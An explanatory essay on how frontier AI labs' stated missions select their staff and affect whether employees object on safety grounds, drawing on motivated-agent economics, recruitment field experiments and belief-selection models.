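# How mission framing selects AI lab staff and constrains their safety dissent

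## What AI labs say they are for, and what counts as safety dissent

Frontier AI labs are companies that train the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta's AI division. They compete for a small pool of researchers and engineers. Besides offering high pay, they tell these people that their work will help bring about artificial general intelligence (AGI) and help make it go well. AGI is an AI system able to do most of the intellectual work that people can do. Mission framing means presenting a job as serving a large purpose like this one.

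The practice matters for safety because outsiders see little of what happens inside a lab. Staff will usually be the first to know that somebody cut a test short or released a model over a colleague's warning, and the public may hear of it only if an employee objects. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) says whistleblowers can surface misconduct and identify systemic risks. It therefore matters whom the mission attracts, what those people will accept once inside, and whether caring about the mission makes them quicker or slower to object.

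### Four stated purposes

The wording in the table comes from OpenAI's Charter; Anthropic's *Making AI systems you can rely on*; Google DeepMind's careers page, *Build AI responsibly to benefit humanity*; and Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published in August 2026. Meta uses "superintelligence" to mean AI beyond human capacity.

| Lab | Stated purpose | Stated means |
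|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | To ensure that AGI "benefits all of humanity" | Building safe AGI itself, or helping others to build it |
| Anthropic | "Responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for humanity's long-term benefit | Building frontier systems, researching their risks, and starting a "race to the top" on safety among developers |
| Google DeepMind | To "build AI responsibly to benefit humanity" | Scientific research, and Google products such as Gemini |
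| Meta | "Personal superintelligence for everyone" | Personal AI agents that people reach through any device, including glasses, with free versions for billions of people |

In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI defines its purpose as an outcome and leaves open who will bring it about. It promises to stop competing with and start assisting a safety-conscious project that comes close to AGI first. A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the other project succeeds within two years. But OpenAI also says it must be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient. An employee who thinks the company is moving too fast can therefore find both support for the complaint and an answer to it in the Charter.

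In *Our principles*, the company's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), kept the mission sentence and put five newer principles under it: democratization, empowerment, universal prosperity, resilience and adaptability. The stated goal is now to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as possible". Altman's list has no equivalent of the promise to stop competing. The closest statement is that he expects OpenAI will at times need to work with governments and other AGI projects on serious safety problems before going further.

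Anthropic can pursue its purpose only by helping to build powerful AI, because a company that wants rivals to compete on safety has to be a rival worth matching. This is one form of the participation argument, which holds that powerful AI is coming anyway, so careful people should be among those building it. Anthropic lists "Put the mission first" among its values for staff and calls the mission "the final arbiter in our decisions". A manager can cite that phrase to overrule an objection as easily as an employee can cite it to raise one.

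Anthropic's purpose also has some legal force because the company is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must weigh stockholders' financial interests against a declared public benefit and the interests of people affected by the company's conduct. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance*, a chapter in the Harvard Law Review, explains that this form largely protects directors who put the mission ahead of profit, but gives stakeholders, including employees, no right to sue directors who do the reverse. Staff can therefore cite the purpose in an argument, but they cannot, as employees, enforce it in court.

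Google DeepMind presents its mission alongside its products. Its careers page uses the mission as the headline, then offers work on Gemini and on image and video generators. Elsewhere, Google DeepMind says AGI could drive "one of the greatest transformations in history". When Google named Koray Kavukcuoglu the unit's new head in August 2026, he told staff that the mission "does not change" and in the next sentence named delivering the Gemini roadmap as the main priority, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026).

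Meta comes closest to describing a product. Zuckerberg sketched the idea in Meta's *Personal Superintelligence* in July 2025, and the longer 2026 essay explains it largely through what an agent might do for its owner, such as monitoring sleep or planning what to bake with a child. Fortune's *Zuckerberg’s vision for an AI assistant is far more intimate than ChatGPT* (Osmonbekov, 2026) contrasts this domestic emphasis with the office agents of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Zuckerberg also disagrees with the other labs about safety. He considers it "fundamentally flawed" to think that developers could, given enough time, align one benevolent superintelligence with everyone's values, and he would rely on a balance of power among many people who each have their own superintelligence. He also in effect attacks the participation argument, professing not to understand why people who expect AI to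 destroy most work and leave humans mattering far less "would rush to build that future".

These differences affect how a safety objection comes across within a company. An Anthropic researcher who thinks a model is not safe enough to release can cite the company's stated purpose. A Meta researcher who wants to withhold capabilities from the public until alignment research catches up is arguing against Meta's stated purpose, even though Zuckerberg lists human control over superintelligence among the company's concerns.

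Stated purposes also change. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) compares the wording in OpenAI's annual tax filings. For 2022 and 2023, the mission was to build general-purpose AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The filing for 2024, made public in November 2025, mentions only AGI benefiting all of humanity. Alnoor Ebrahim, the Tufts University professor who first noticed the change, argued that OpenAI's boards will be hard to hold accountable for safety without an explicit reference to it. OpenAI answered that the words had changed "to serve the same goal".

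The missing word is weak evidence of a new purpose, because the Charter had used nearly the same short sentence since 2018. That earlier wording doesn't weaken Ebrahim's point about accountability or the significance of losing the clause about financial return. The general worry is mission drift, an organisation's gradual departure from the purpose it recruited people to serve. When a lab drifts, the people who joined for that purpose still hold it to a standard that its managers no longer apply.

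### Forms of safety dissent

Safety dissent is any act by which staff oppose their lab's conduct on safety grounds. *Articulating, antagonizing, and displacing*, a 1997 paper by the communication scholar Jeffrey Kassing, defines dissent at work more broadly, as expressing disagreement that comes from feeling apart from one's organisation. Kassing argues that employees feel apart when they see a gap between how things are and how they want them to be. This account is somewhat harder to apply to lab staff, since they can feel apart from management precisely because they feel close to the mission. Kassing built partly on the economist Albert Hirschman's distinction between voice, objecting while staying, and exit, leaving.

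The mildest form of safety dissent is an internal objection to a manager, in a meeting or through a formal channel. Some labs promise such channels in their published safety policies. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), which grades those policies, gave the AI company xAI 75% for "speak-up culture". The grade was based on xAI's promise that employees may report noncompliance anonymously and with protection from retaliation, and on its statement that they have the right to go to government agencies about imminent threats to public safety. The paper also found that the policy gave few details.

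Refusing a task goes further, because the employer has to respond. *A Primer on Ethics in Mathematics* (2026) describes the usual sequence to students. A worker tells the employer or colleagues that the request is wrong, which is sometimes enough to change it. If told that this is the job, the worker can give in, which the primer considers an entirely reasonable choice for an individual. If the worker objects again, the employer may threaten dismissal. The primer advises that a worker who accepts some of the consequences can still affect the outcome.

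A public letter takes an objection outside the lab. The standard example is *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, which current and former lab employees issued in June 2024. Resigning with a public statement combines exit with voice. Resigning in silence is harder to classify because the person may have left over safety, but outsiders, and perhaps managers, cannot distinguish that from leaving for better pay.

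The most extreme form of dissent is taking information to a regulator or the press. This is what people usually mean by whistleblowing, and it is the form the law addresses most explicitly. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* notes that protections in the United States have generally been stronger for public employees than for private ones. Private companies build most frontier models. California has since narrowed the gap with SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, the act bars retaliation against employees and contractors who report catastrophic risks, and requires employers to tell staff about their rights. *California SB 53* (2025) requires a catastrophic risk to be "foreseeable and material", among other things, so general unease about the pace of work would probably not qualify.

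This order follows how far an objection reaches beyond the lab's control. It is only a rough guide to the consequences for the person objecting. An engineer who refuses a task alone may lose their job, while someone who signs a letter with hundreds of others may go unnoticed.

Counting signatures on a public letter also reveals little about dissent unless one knows where each signatory's employer stood. In July 2026 more than 1,200 staff of the leading labs signed "Pacing the Frontier", which asks the US government to help develop the means to slow AI development if that becomes necessary. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and several of its cofounders, and that the statement did not ask any company to slow down at that time. An Anthropic engineer who signed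 it was therefore publicly agreeing with the company's leadership. In February 2026, Google and OpenAI staff signed a letter backing Anthropic's limits on military uses of AI. Axios' *Google, OpenAI workers push for military AI limits* (2026) presented it as a test of whether such workers could get their own employers to adopt similar limits, and some of them signed anonymously. Signing that letter was dissent, and it was safety dissent if military use counts as a safety matter. An Anthropic employee who published the same views would have been supporting the company.

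### The thesis and its rivals

The argument that mission framing holds back safety dissent has four premises:

1. The framing attracts people with particular wants and beliefs, for example a wish to shape a historic technology and a belief that AGI is close.
2. Hiring and retention strengthen that sorting, because labs choose candidates who share the purpose, and people who stop sharing it tend to leave.
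3. People sorted in this way accept more in the mission's name, whether that means longer hours or a faster release than they would tolerate elsewhere.
4. They lose more by objecting. The cost of dissent is everything a person expects to lose by it, and for committed staff this includes friends and influence on the mission as well as pay, career and legal safety.

The opposite thesis is that committed staff object more than others, because they care whether the lab keeps to its purpose and can tell when it doesn't. The money explanation is that pay keeps people quiet whatever they believe, especially pay in shares whose value depends on the lab's commercial success.

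The first premise has some support, mostly anecdotal. *AI companies are competing for talent with more than pay packages* (Lazzaro, 2024) argued that a lab's safety record was beginning to matter in recruitment, citing a run of safety-related resignations at OpenAI and one senior researcher's move to Anthropic. The article also mentions reported pay packages as high as $10 million, so the influence of mission is hard to separate from that of money. *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* emphasizes money, arguing that "superstakeholders", its term for employees, suppliers and others with a large stake in a lab's future profits, push the lab towards profit even when its legal structure restrains ordinary shareholders.

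These mechanisms can all produce silence that looks the same from outside. One employee has come to think that a rushed release serves the mission and sees nothing to object to. A second sees the problem but fears losing influence over what the lab does next, and a third is waiting for shares to vest. These cases need different remedies, since better legal protection might help the second employee but would do nothing for the first, who has no objection.

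No published study appears to have tested both whether mission framing influences who joins frontier labs and whether it then discourages those staff from raising safety concerns. The closest is probably *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), which draws on observation of industry workshops and 25 interviews with people doing ethics work in technology companies. These workers struggled to get their concerns prioritised in firms where power centred on launching products. But raising concerns was their job, so the study provides little evidence about whether a committed engineer with no such duty would speak up.

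## Motivated agents and mission matching

*Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (2005) sets out a simple model of what an employer gains by hiring people who share its purpose. In it, Besley and Ghatak tried to explain how organisations such as schools, hospitals and public agencies get hard work from people without paying large bonuses. In this literature, a motivated agent is a worker who gains personally, apart from pay, when the employer achieves its purpose. Mission matching is the pairing of workers with employers who share their purpose. The theory covers companies as well as charities. One of Besley and Ghatak's examples is the Body Shop, a cosmetics chain that advertised its opposition to animal testing.

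The model defines precisely how committed staff are cheaper to employ, and it can be used to make a rough estimate of what a lab loses when those staff stop believing in the lab. It does not include dissent.

### The model step by step

An employer needs a worker to carry out a project that either succeeds or fails. The worker chooses an effort level e between 0 and 1, which equals the chance of success. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra bit costs more than the one before. The employer sees only the outcome, so it offers a fixed wage plus a bonus b for success. Because the worker has no savings to forfeit, the fixed wage cannot fall below some minimum. The employer pays that minimum, since a higher fixed wage would not increase effort. The minimum is zero in the figures below.

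Success is worth π to the employer. To the worker it is worth b in money, plus a personal payoff θ if the worker cares about the mission. The worker's expected payoff is therefore

e(b + θ) − e²/2.

One more unit of effort brings in b + θ and costs e, so the worker stops where the two are equal:

e = b + θ.

A unit of mission payoff motivates the worker exactly as much as a unit of bonus, and only the bonus costs the employer anything.

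The employer keeps π − b if the project succeeds, so its expected gain is (π − b)e, which equals (π − b)(b + θ). A larger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the proceeds. Setting the derivative, π − θ − 2b, to zero gives

b = (π − θ)/2, and hence e = (π + θ)/2.

Each one-unit increase in θ, the value a worker places on success, lowers the bonus by half a unit but still raises effort by half a unit. A worker who values success more than the employer does gets no bonus.

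Suppose success is worth 0.8 to the employer, and compare a worker indifferent to the mission with one whose θ is 0.4.

| | Unmatched worker (θ = 0) | Matched worker (θ = 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus for success | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Effort, and chance of success | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Employer's expected gain | 0.16 | 0.36 |
| Worker's expected bonus | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Worker's expected payoff, counting the mission and the cost of effort | 0.08 | 0.18 |

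The matched worker puts in 50% more effort than the unmatched worker for half the bonus. The effort costs 0.18 and the expected bonus is only 0.12, but the mission payoff more than makes up the difference.

These numbers break one of the paper's conditions. Besley and Ghatak assume that π + θ, the effort the two sides would agree on if the employer could observe it, is less than 1, because effort is a probability and cannot exceed 1. Here the sum is 1.2. The results still hold because the worker chooses an effort of only 0.6, and reducing both payoffs by a quarter would satisfy the condition without changing the comparison.

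A more important assumption is that the worker has no very good alternative. If the matched worker could get more than 0.18 elsewhere, or the unmatched worker more than 0.08, the employer would have to raise its offer. In that case, if the alternative is worth u, the bonus becomes √(2u) − θ and effort becomes √(2u). For example, if both workers could get 0.245 elsewhere, both give an effort of 0.7, the unmatched worker for a bonus of 0.7 and the matched worker for 0.3. Matching then produces no extra effort, and the employer benefits only by paying the matched worker a bonus that is smaller by θ.

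AI labs are probably closer to this second case, since their researchers have excellent alternatives. But the discount depends on the alternative offering only money. If a rival lab offers the same mission payoff plus its own bonus, then under the formula the first lab must match that bonus in full, and the discount disappears. Besley and Ghatak (2006), in *Sorting with Motivated Agents*, describe something similar in schools, where weaker schools bid up the bonuses of scarce good teachers. A lab can therefore expect its mission to save it money only to the extent that staff think its rivals' missions are worse.

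Besley and Ghatak show that when workers can move freely, the market settles only once each employer has workers who share its mission. A matched pair has more value to divide than a mismatched pair, so a mismatched worker and a like-minded employer can always agree on terms they both prefer. A larger bonus raises any given worker's effort. But among mission-driven organisations whose workers have equally good alternatives, those that pay larger bonuses should get less effort, because their staff are poorly matched to their missions.

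Besley and Ghatak find some support for the theory in studies of American hospitals. For-profit hospitals rely more on performance bonuses for managers than non-profit hospitals do. As managed care spread and competition increased, non-profit hospitals also began to tie top managers' pay more closely to economic results. The model predicts this change when profit-seeking employers start to offer managers better alternatives.

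### Mission drift and resistance to change

The calculations so far assume a fixed mission. Besley and Ghatak also consider an employer that can choose its mission, such as a school whose curriculum could lie anywhere between secular and strongly religious. If the contract can specify the curriculum, and the school and the teacher want different ones, the school in their example does best by choosing one halfway between. It compromises because a teacher who likes the curriculum works harder and needs a smaller bonus.

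If the contract cannot specify the mission, the employer will choose the mission it prefers once the worker has signed. Workers who expect this will be hard to recruit, and others will lose motivation when it happens. Mission drift arises this way in the model, and Besley and Ghatak consider it a reason to have a board of trustees that protects the mission.

In the worked example, a matched worker on a bonus of 0.2 who stops believing in the mission cuts effort from 0.6 to 0.2. The employer's expected gain falls from 0.36 to 0.12, and raising the bonus to 0.4 brings it back only to 0.16. The worker's payoff drops from 0.18 to 0.02 before any increase in the bonus, so almost any other job looks better. In Hirschman's terms, the model has exit but no voice, because a disillusioned worker can slack or leave but has no way to tell the employer that it is making a mistake.

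Matching also makes an organisation harder to change. In the example, the employer's gain is (π + θ)²/4, so it depends on the sum of the two payoffs. If a reform raises the value of success to the employer from 0.8 to 0.9 but annoys the staff, so that θ falls from 0.4 to 0.2, the sum drops from 1.2 to 1.1 and the employer's gain from 0.36 to about 0.30. An employer whose workers cared only about money would gain by adopting the same reform. Besley and Ghatak use this to explain why people often find public bureaucracies conservative and resistant to innovation, especially when reformers judge success by financial measures.

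This conservatism can help or harm safety, depending on why the staff joined. People who came to a lab mainly to build AGI may lose enthusiasm if its leaders decide to slow down, and the delay would then reduce staff effort as well as revenue. People who came to make AGI go well may react in the same way if the leaders cut safety testing to release a model sooner. Leaders who foresee that reaction have a reason to leave the testing alone, even if nobody complains. In both cases, matched staff defend the mission they joined for, even against their own leaders, but nothing in the model ensures that the mission is worth defending. Besley and Ghatak concede that their account may be too rosy, because some missions are ideological, religious or political and may not benefit society.

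The protection is also temporary. Morale and output fall after a change of mission, but Besley and Ghatak expect them to recover as people who dislike the new mission leave and people who like it join. They quote the political scientist James Q. Wilson's advice that one way to change an organisation is to get it to recruit professionals who favour the change. A lab that is doubling its staff can do this quickly, because people who remember the old mission soon become a minority.

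Workers' motivation may also change after they join. The 2005 model takes each worker's θ as given, but in an early draft of *Market Incentives and the Evolution of Intrinsic Motivation*, Besley and Ghatak (2016) let it spread or fade through contact with colleagues. If that is right, some of the commitment at a mission-driven employer will have developed on the job, and a study of recruits alone would miss it.

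### Public service motivation

Testing any of this requires a measure of how much people care, and the best-known one comes from the study of government. In *The Motivational Bases of Public Service*, James Perry and Lois Wise (1990) defined public service motivation as a predisposition to respond to motives found mainly or only in public institutions. Some of these motives are rational, such as enjoying a part in making policy. Others come from a sense of duty or from feeling for other people. Perry and Wise expected people with more of this motivation to seek out public jobs, and organisations full of such people to depend less on material rewards. Besley and Ghatak later derived much the same conclusion mathematically.

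Perry turned the idea into a questionnaire in 1996. Respondents say how far they agree with statements about policymaking, the public interest, compassion and self-sacrifice, and researchers add up the answers. Later studies have adapted the list. J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in field experiments on poverty, reports in its summary *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees* that applicants for government jobs in Mexico answered questions about policymaking, social justice, civic duty and compassion. Other researchers have used such scales to study who reports wrongdoing at work.

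The public service motivation scale measures a general disposition, whereas θ is specific to a particular worker in a particular job. Someone who scores very high might get no mission payoff from working at a frontier lab, and might prefer to work for the agency that regulates it. Scores are also self-reported, so job applicants can easily inflate them and have an obvious reason to do so.

Some researchers have tried other measures. In Zambia, a team asked applicants whether they expected to stay in their community, and had them pick the pair of circles that best described them from a set in which "self" and "community" overlapped to different degrees. In an American experiment, students could split $100 between themselves and a presidential campaign, so claiming strong feelings at least cost them money.

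### Working for a cause one shares or opposes

*Motivating Agents* (Carpenter and Gong, 2013) is the clearest test of how matching affects effort. Carpenter and Gong surveyed students at their college about politics before the 2012 US presidential election. About two weeks later, they began bringing students into a laboratory, 207 in all, to address and stuff campaign letters for either Barack Obama or Mitt Romney. They assigned the candidate at random, so some Democrats worked for Romney. Random assignment matters because people usually choose their employer, which makes it very hard to tell whether a mission makes people work harder or just attracts hard workers. Everyone was paid $20 for the 15-minute task, and some were also paid 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

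Students working for the candidate they preferred completed 15.63 letters on average, 72% more than the 9.07 completed by students working for the other candidate. Much of the gap came from refusals, since about a third of the mismatched students completed no letters, compared with one matched student. Among students who did some work, the matched students completed 19% more letters.

Dislike of the wrong cause seems to have affected output more than enthusiasm for the right one. Carpenter and Gong used the students who had kept all of the $100 as a rough baseline for people with weak preferences. Matched students produced 27% more than this group, and mismatched students produced 43% less. This comparison is less reliable than the main one because the researchers could not assign weak preferences at random. Besley and Ghatak's model leaves out this kind of aversion, since θ cannot be negative.

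Paying by the letter raised the output of mismatched students by 86%, from 6.33 letters to 11.75, but that of matched students by only 13%, from 14.65 to 16.57. Quite small payments thus recovered about two thirds of the output lost to mismatch, which suggests that staff who turn against a lab's conduct might still keep contributing to it if they are paid. The effect on refusal was less clear, because the payments raised the share of mismatched students who did any work by about 15 percentage points, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.107). The stakes were also tiny. Students had little to feel guilty about in taking the money, since a quarter of an hour of letter writing was not going to change the election result in Ohio.

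Other experiments also show that a mission raises effort, but their results on bonuses are mixed. Gerhards (2013) ran an online experiment with employees of a humanitarian non-profit, reported in *Incentives for Motivated Agents*. The employees chose higher effort at every rate of pay when the project matched their own mission. Gerhards also saw signs that high bonuses crowded out motivation, but Carpenter and Gong found no such effect.

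There is also evidence that employers take advantage of workers' sense of mission. *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives* found that people worked harder when their effort produced a donation to charity, even one somebody else had picked, and that employers who did not share this motivation exploited it. Carpenter and Gong make a similar point about Apple's American shops. Staff there earned about $25,000 a year in 2012, and many stayed although their skills should have earned them more elsewhere. A former employee explained that working for Apple felt like working for a "greater good". Employers can therefore benefit from this feeling even if they are not charities and have no unusual purpose.

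### Whether high pay drives out the motivated

Very high pay could fill AI labs with people who came for the money. Three field experiments tested milder versions of this concern by changing what potential applicants heard about a job and measuring who applied. *Strengthening State Capabilities* (Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi, 2012) studied a government recruitment drive in Mexico. *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent* (Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment run with Zambia's health ministry. *Financial Incentives as Signals* (Deserranno, 2019) studied recruitment in Uganda by BRAC, a large non-governmental organisation.

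| Study | Job | What the researchers varied | Social motivation of applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dal Bó and colleagues | Community development agent in poor and violent areas | Advertised monthly wage: 5,000 or 3,750 pesos | 0.09 standard deviations higher at the higher wage |
| Ashraf and colleagues | Rural community health assistant | Posters that stressed either a career or service to the community | Average score of 2.34 with career posters and 2.51 with service posters, a gap that could be chance |
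| Deserranno | Village health promoter | How much the job would reportedly earn | Strongly prosocial candidates less likely to apply when advertised earnings were higher |

In Mexico, 2,254 people applied for 350 posts across 106 recruitment sites. J-PAL reports that a higher wage attracted applicants who scored better on an IQ test and had earned 22% more in their previous jobs. These applicants showed no less public service motivation than the others. The higher wage also raised the share of candidates who accepted an offer by 15 percentage points, from 43%. The researchers did not follow the recruits into the job, so the study does not show whether people who came for the higher wage served the public better or worse.

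Deserranno found the opposite pattern in Uganda. Her explanation is that candidates who were told to expect higher earnings concluded that the job did less good for the community. According to a summary of *Financial Incentives as Signals*, the higher figure brought in 36% more applicants, which made vacancies easier to fill. But it discouraged the most socially motivated women, who stayed longer and performed better once hired.

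One likely reason for the difference is that the Ugandan health promoters, as Ashraf and colleagues point out, did commercial work as well as health work. When a job mixes the two, candidates have to guess which matters more to the employer, and the pay gives them a clue. The Mexican development agents worked for the government in deprived areas, so an extra 1,250 pesos probably did little to make their job look commercial. Frontier labs resemble the Ugandan case because they sell products and also claim a public purpose. A candidate offered an enormous salary by a lab might reasonably wonder whether that purpose is mostly for show.

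The Zambian study is the most informative of the three because it followed recruits after they started work. The government was replacing informal village health workers with civil servants, and officials worried that the promise of a career would attract people with no interest in the villages. Ashraf and colleagues randomly divided 48 districts into two groups. Recruitment posters presented the job as a chance to "boost your career" in one group and as a chance to serve the community in the other. Of the applicants, 1,585 came to an interview.

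The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. On average these applicants may have been slightly less socially motivated, but the best qualified among them were as motivated as the best qualified in the other group, and selection panels hired mainly the best qualified. All recruits then trained together for a year and learned the same facts about promotion, so later differences in their work should reflect who they were rather than the rewards they expected. Recruits from the districts with career posters made 29% more household visits, and the share of underweight young children in the communities they served was 25% lower.

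Ashraf and colleagues explain why talent and social motivation went together among the most able applicants, even if the two are unrelated in the general population. Very able people usually have good alternatives, and the value of those alternatives rises faster with ability than the value of a modestly paid health job. Those who apply anyway must care a good deal about the work. Less able applicants give up less by applying, so their applications are weaker evidence of their motives.

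The experiments give little support to a general rule that better rewards drive out motivated people. They suggest that this can happen when applicants are unsure what the employer wants, and that how an employer chooses among applicants may matter as much as who applies. An employer that had chosen at random among applicants in the Zambian career districts might well have hired less socially motivated staff.

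### Professionals who accept less

Two other studies measured how much pay people will give up for a job they find worthwhile. Scott Stern's *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004) looked at biologists with doctorates who had several job offers. It compared each person's offers with one another, because the best scientists tend to be offered both more freedom and more money, which hides any trade-off when different people are compared. Firms that let their scientists take part in open science, for instance by publishing their results, offered lower salaries.

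Stern's biologists are the workers in these studies most like AI researchers. But they gave up pay for the freedom to do science, and publishing also builds a career, so their choices are weak evidence of whether scientists would accept lower pay to serve the public. Similarly, a researcher who picks a frontier lab over a better-paid job in finance may be drawn by the mission, or by the chance to work on the most interesting models with the most computing power.

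Vanessa Burbano's *Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements* (2016) came closer to testing mission framing itself. In field experiments on two online labour marketplaces, Burbano told some prospective workers about the employer's socially responsible practices and compared how much pay people wanted for the job. Those who heard the message were willing to work for less, and the strongest performers responded most. Since the task was the same for everyone, the difference came from the description of the employer. But these were short online jobs, and a worker who felt misled could stop taking them. A person who moves to San Francisco for a lab's mission has much more to lose if the description turns out to be wrong.

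### From health posts to AI labs

The Zambian argument depends on pay being modest, so it mostly doesn't apply to AI labs. An able nurse gives something up by taking a village post, whereas an able machine-learning researcher who joins a frontier lab may be taking the best-paid job on offer. In that case, the decision to join is almost no evidence of the researcher's motives. Turning down a larger offer from another lab, or leaving a lab for a government post at a fraction of the salary, would be stronger evidence.

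The sums are also much smaller than AI lab pay. The higher wage in Mexico was a third more than the lower one, and the health assistants in Zambia started on $290 a month. These cases are weak evidence that pay large enough to make somebody rich within a few years has no effect on who applies. The Ugandan result suggests that it does, at least for employers whose purpose is open to doubt.

Labs also differ from Besley and Ghatak's model in that financial rewards and the mission can conflict. In the model, the bonus and the mission payoff both arrive when the project succeeds, so a worker never has to choose between them. At a lab, a rushed release may raise the value of employees' shares while making the future the lab promised less likely. Staff with a large financial stake and a strong commitment to safety would then have reasons both to want the release and to oppose it, and the model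 cannot be used to predict which reasons would prevail.

The measures may fit AI researchers badly because they were designed to explain why people become civil servants. A questionnaire about compassion and civic duty may pick up some of what draws people to a frontier lab, but it has no questions about how soon AGI will arrive or whether it will be safer if careful people build it. Two engineers could give identical answers about serving the public and still disagree about whether taking the job would help or endanger the public.

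## Selection by belief

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a single number describes how much a worker gains when the employer succeeds. At a frontier lab, that number depends on how much the person wants AGI to go well and whether they think the lab's work makes that more likely. An engineer who cares a lot about the outcome but thinks the lab is making it worse gains nothing from the lab's success. The number may even be negative, as it seems to have been for the Democrats who refused to stuff envelopes for Mitt Romney.

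Belief selection is the sorting of people into an organisation by what they think is true, rather than by what they want. It could explain why some staff see no problem with a release that worries outsiders.

### How unbiased people form a biased group

To illustrate this sorting with made-up numbers, suppose a lab's work does exactly as much good as harm, so its true net value is 0. Nobody can observe that value, so each engineer in a large pool of possible recruits estimates it. The estimates follow a normal distribution (a bell curve) with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so the pool is right on average and each engineer is as likely to guess too high as too low. Engineers join the lab if their estimate exceeds 1, because they won't change jobs unless the work looks clearly worthwhile.

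About 16% of the pool joins, and the joiners' average estimate is about 1.5. They are the people whose errors were large and favourable, and nobody misled or pressured them.

Now suppose the lab drops an important safety test, which lowers the true value of its work to −1. Everyone in the pool, including the joiners, hears the news and lowers their estimate by 1. As a result, 84% of the whole pool now correctly judge the work harmful, but none of the joiners do, because their estimates all started above 1 and are still above 0.

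Worse news has a different effect:

| Fall in everyone's estimate | Share of whole pool judging the work harmful | Share of joiners judging it harmful |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% |
| 1 | 84% | 0% |
| 1.5 | 93% | 58% |
| 2 | 98% | 86% |

Opinion inside the lab changes late and then fast. If real labs behave at all like this, a lack of internal objections is weak evidence that nothing is wrong. A sudden wave of objections also needn't mean the latest event was the worst.

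The bias is larger when people disagree more to begin with. If engineers joined whenever their estimate was above 0, the joiners' average would be 0.8. If better evidence halved the spread of estimates, that average would be 0.4. People disagree widely about what building AGI will do to the world, so the bias at AI labs could be large.

In *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (2004), the economist Eric Van den Steen modeled people who start from different beliefs but reason correctly from them. When such people choose the action they think most likely to succeed, they are more likely to pick one whose chances they have overestimated than one whose chances they have underestimated. In his model, the same mechanism makes people credit success to their own choice, blame failure on outside circumstances, and overestimate their control over the outcome. A recruit who joins a lab to make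 it safer could easily overestimate their control in this way.

A careful person could correct for this bias by asking why equally well-informed people turned the job down, but people don't seem to do so reliably. *Good Choice, Bad Judgment* reports four studies in which students and managers behaved as if unaware of the problem and were overoptimistic about the options they chose. Selection differs from motivated reasoning, in which people inflate their opinion of something because they want it to be true. With selection, people overrate an option even before they choose it. Lab staff may also talk themselves and one another into believing in the work after they arrive, but the bias in the example can arise without self-deception.

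### How hiring and departures add to the bias

The engineers in the example sort themselves, but employers also select people by belief. In a later paper, *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010), Van den Steen argues that when results depend on good decisions, managers prefer to hire people who share their beliefs, because they expect those people to decide as they would. Applicants prefer like-minded managers for the same reason. Colleagues' beliefs then grow closer as they learn from the same experiences. This can happen even if nobody values agreement for its own sake. A lab leader who thinks it is safest to stay at the frontier may think a candidate who doubts this has poor judgement, and reject them without seeing the decision as a test of opinion.

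In the 1980s, the psychologist Benjamin Schneider described a similar process in his attraction-selection-attrition model. The model holds that an organisation's character depends on who is attracted to it, whom it selects and who stays (Schneider, 2020, *People Management in Work Organizations*). Schneider thinks Chrysler and Mercedes failed to merge successfully because they employed different kinds of people. According to *Do People Make the Place?* (Bretz, Ash and Dreher, 1988), the model predicts that staff grow more alike over time and the organisation becomes less able to respond to threats and opportunities. It then stagnates and eventually declines unless somebody counteracts the process. Yet a lab that screens for commitment to its mission is following ordinary management advice. Schneider (2020) also advised companies to hire and keep people who fit their strategic goals, since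 these people perform better.

The evidence for the model is mixed. Bretz and colleagues tested the attraction stage on university students, most of them in their final year. They measured 14 psychological needs, including achievement, order and autonomy. The students then watched staged interviews with two invented employers, one that rewarded individual performance and one that rewarded collective effort, and accepted a job offer from one of them. Students who chose different employers differed only in their need for achievement.

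Studies of people already at work found more. In *Personality and organizations*, Schneider, Smith and colleagues compared about 13,000 managers from 142 American organisations and found that personality varied by organisation. *Homogeneity of Personality in Occupations and Organizations* criticised the kind of statistical test behind such findings for using differences between organisations to judge how alike people are within them. Two firms can have different averages while each employs a wide mix of people. But a more direct test, on 1,103 managers from 25 organisations, also generally supported the model.

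These studies make it plausible that organisations sort their members. But they measured personality, and people with very different personalities can share a belief, so it is an extrapolation to say that AI labs sort staff by what they think of the lab's effect on the world.

### Forecasts of human-level AI

Some evidence on beliefs comes from AI research, though it concerns when AI will arrive, not whether building it is wise. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, argued in *Selection bias from optimistic experts* that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to go into AI, especially AGI research, so experts' forecasts will generally be too early. The group tested this on public predictions collected by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit concerned with AI risk.

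Grace (2015) reported in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that the median AGI researcher expected human-level AI 18 years sooner than the median researcher elsewhere in AI. About 85% of the AGI researchers expected it sooner than the other group's median. The groups were very small, with 13 statements from AGI researchers and 16 from other AI researchers, so 85% probably means 11 people.

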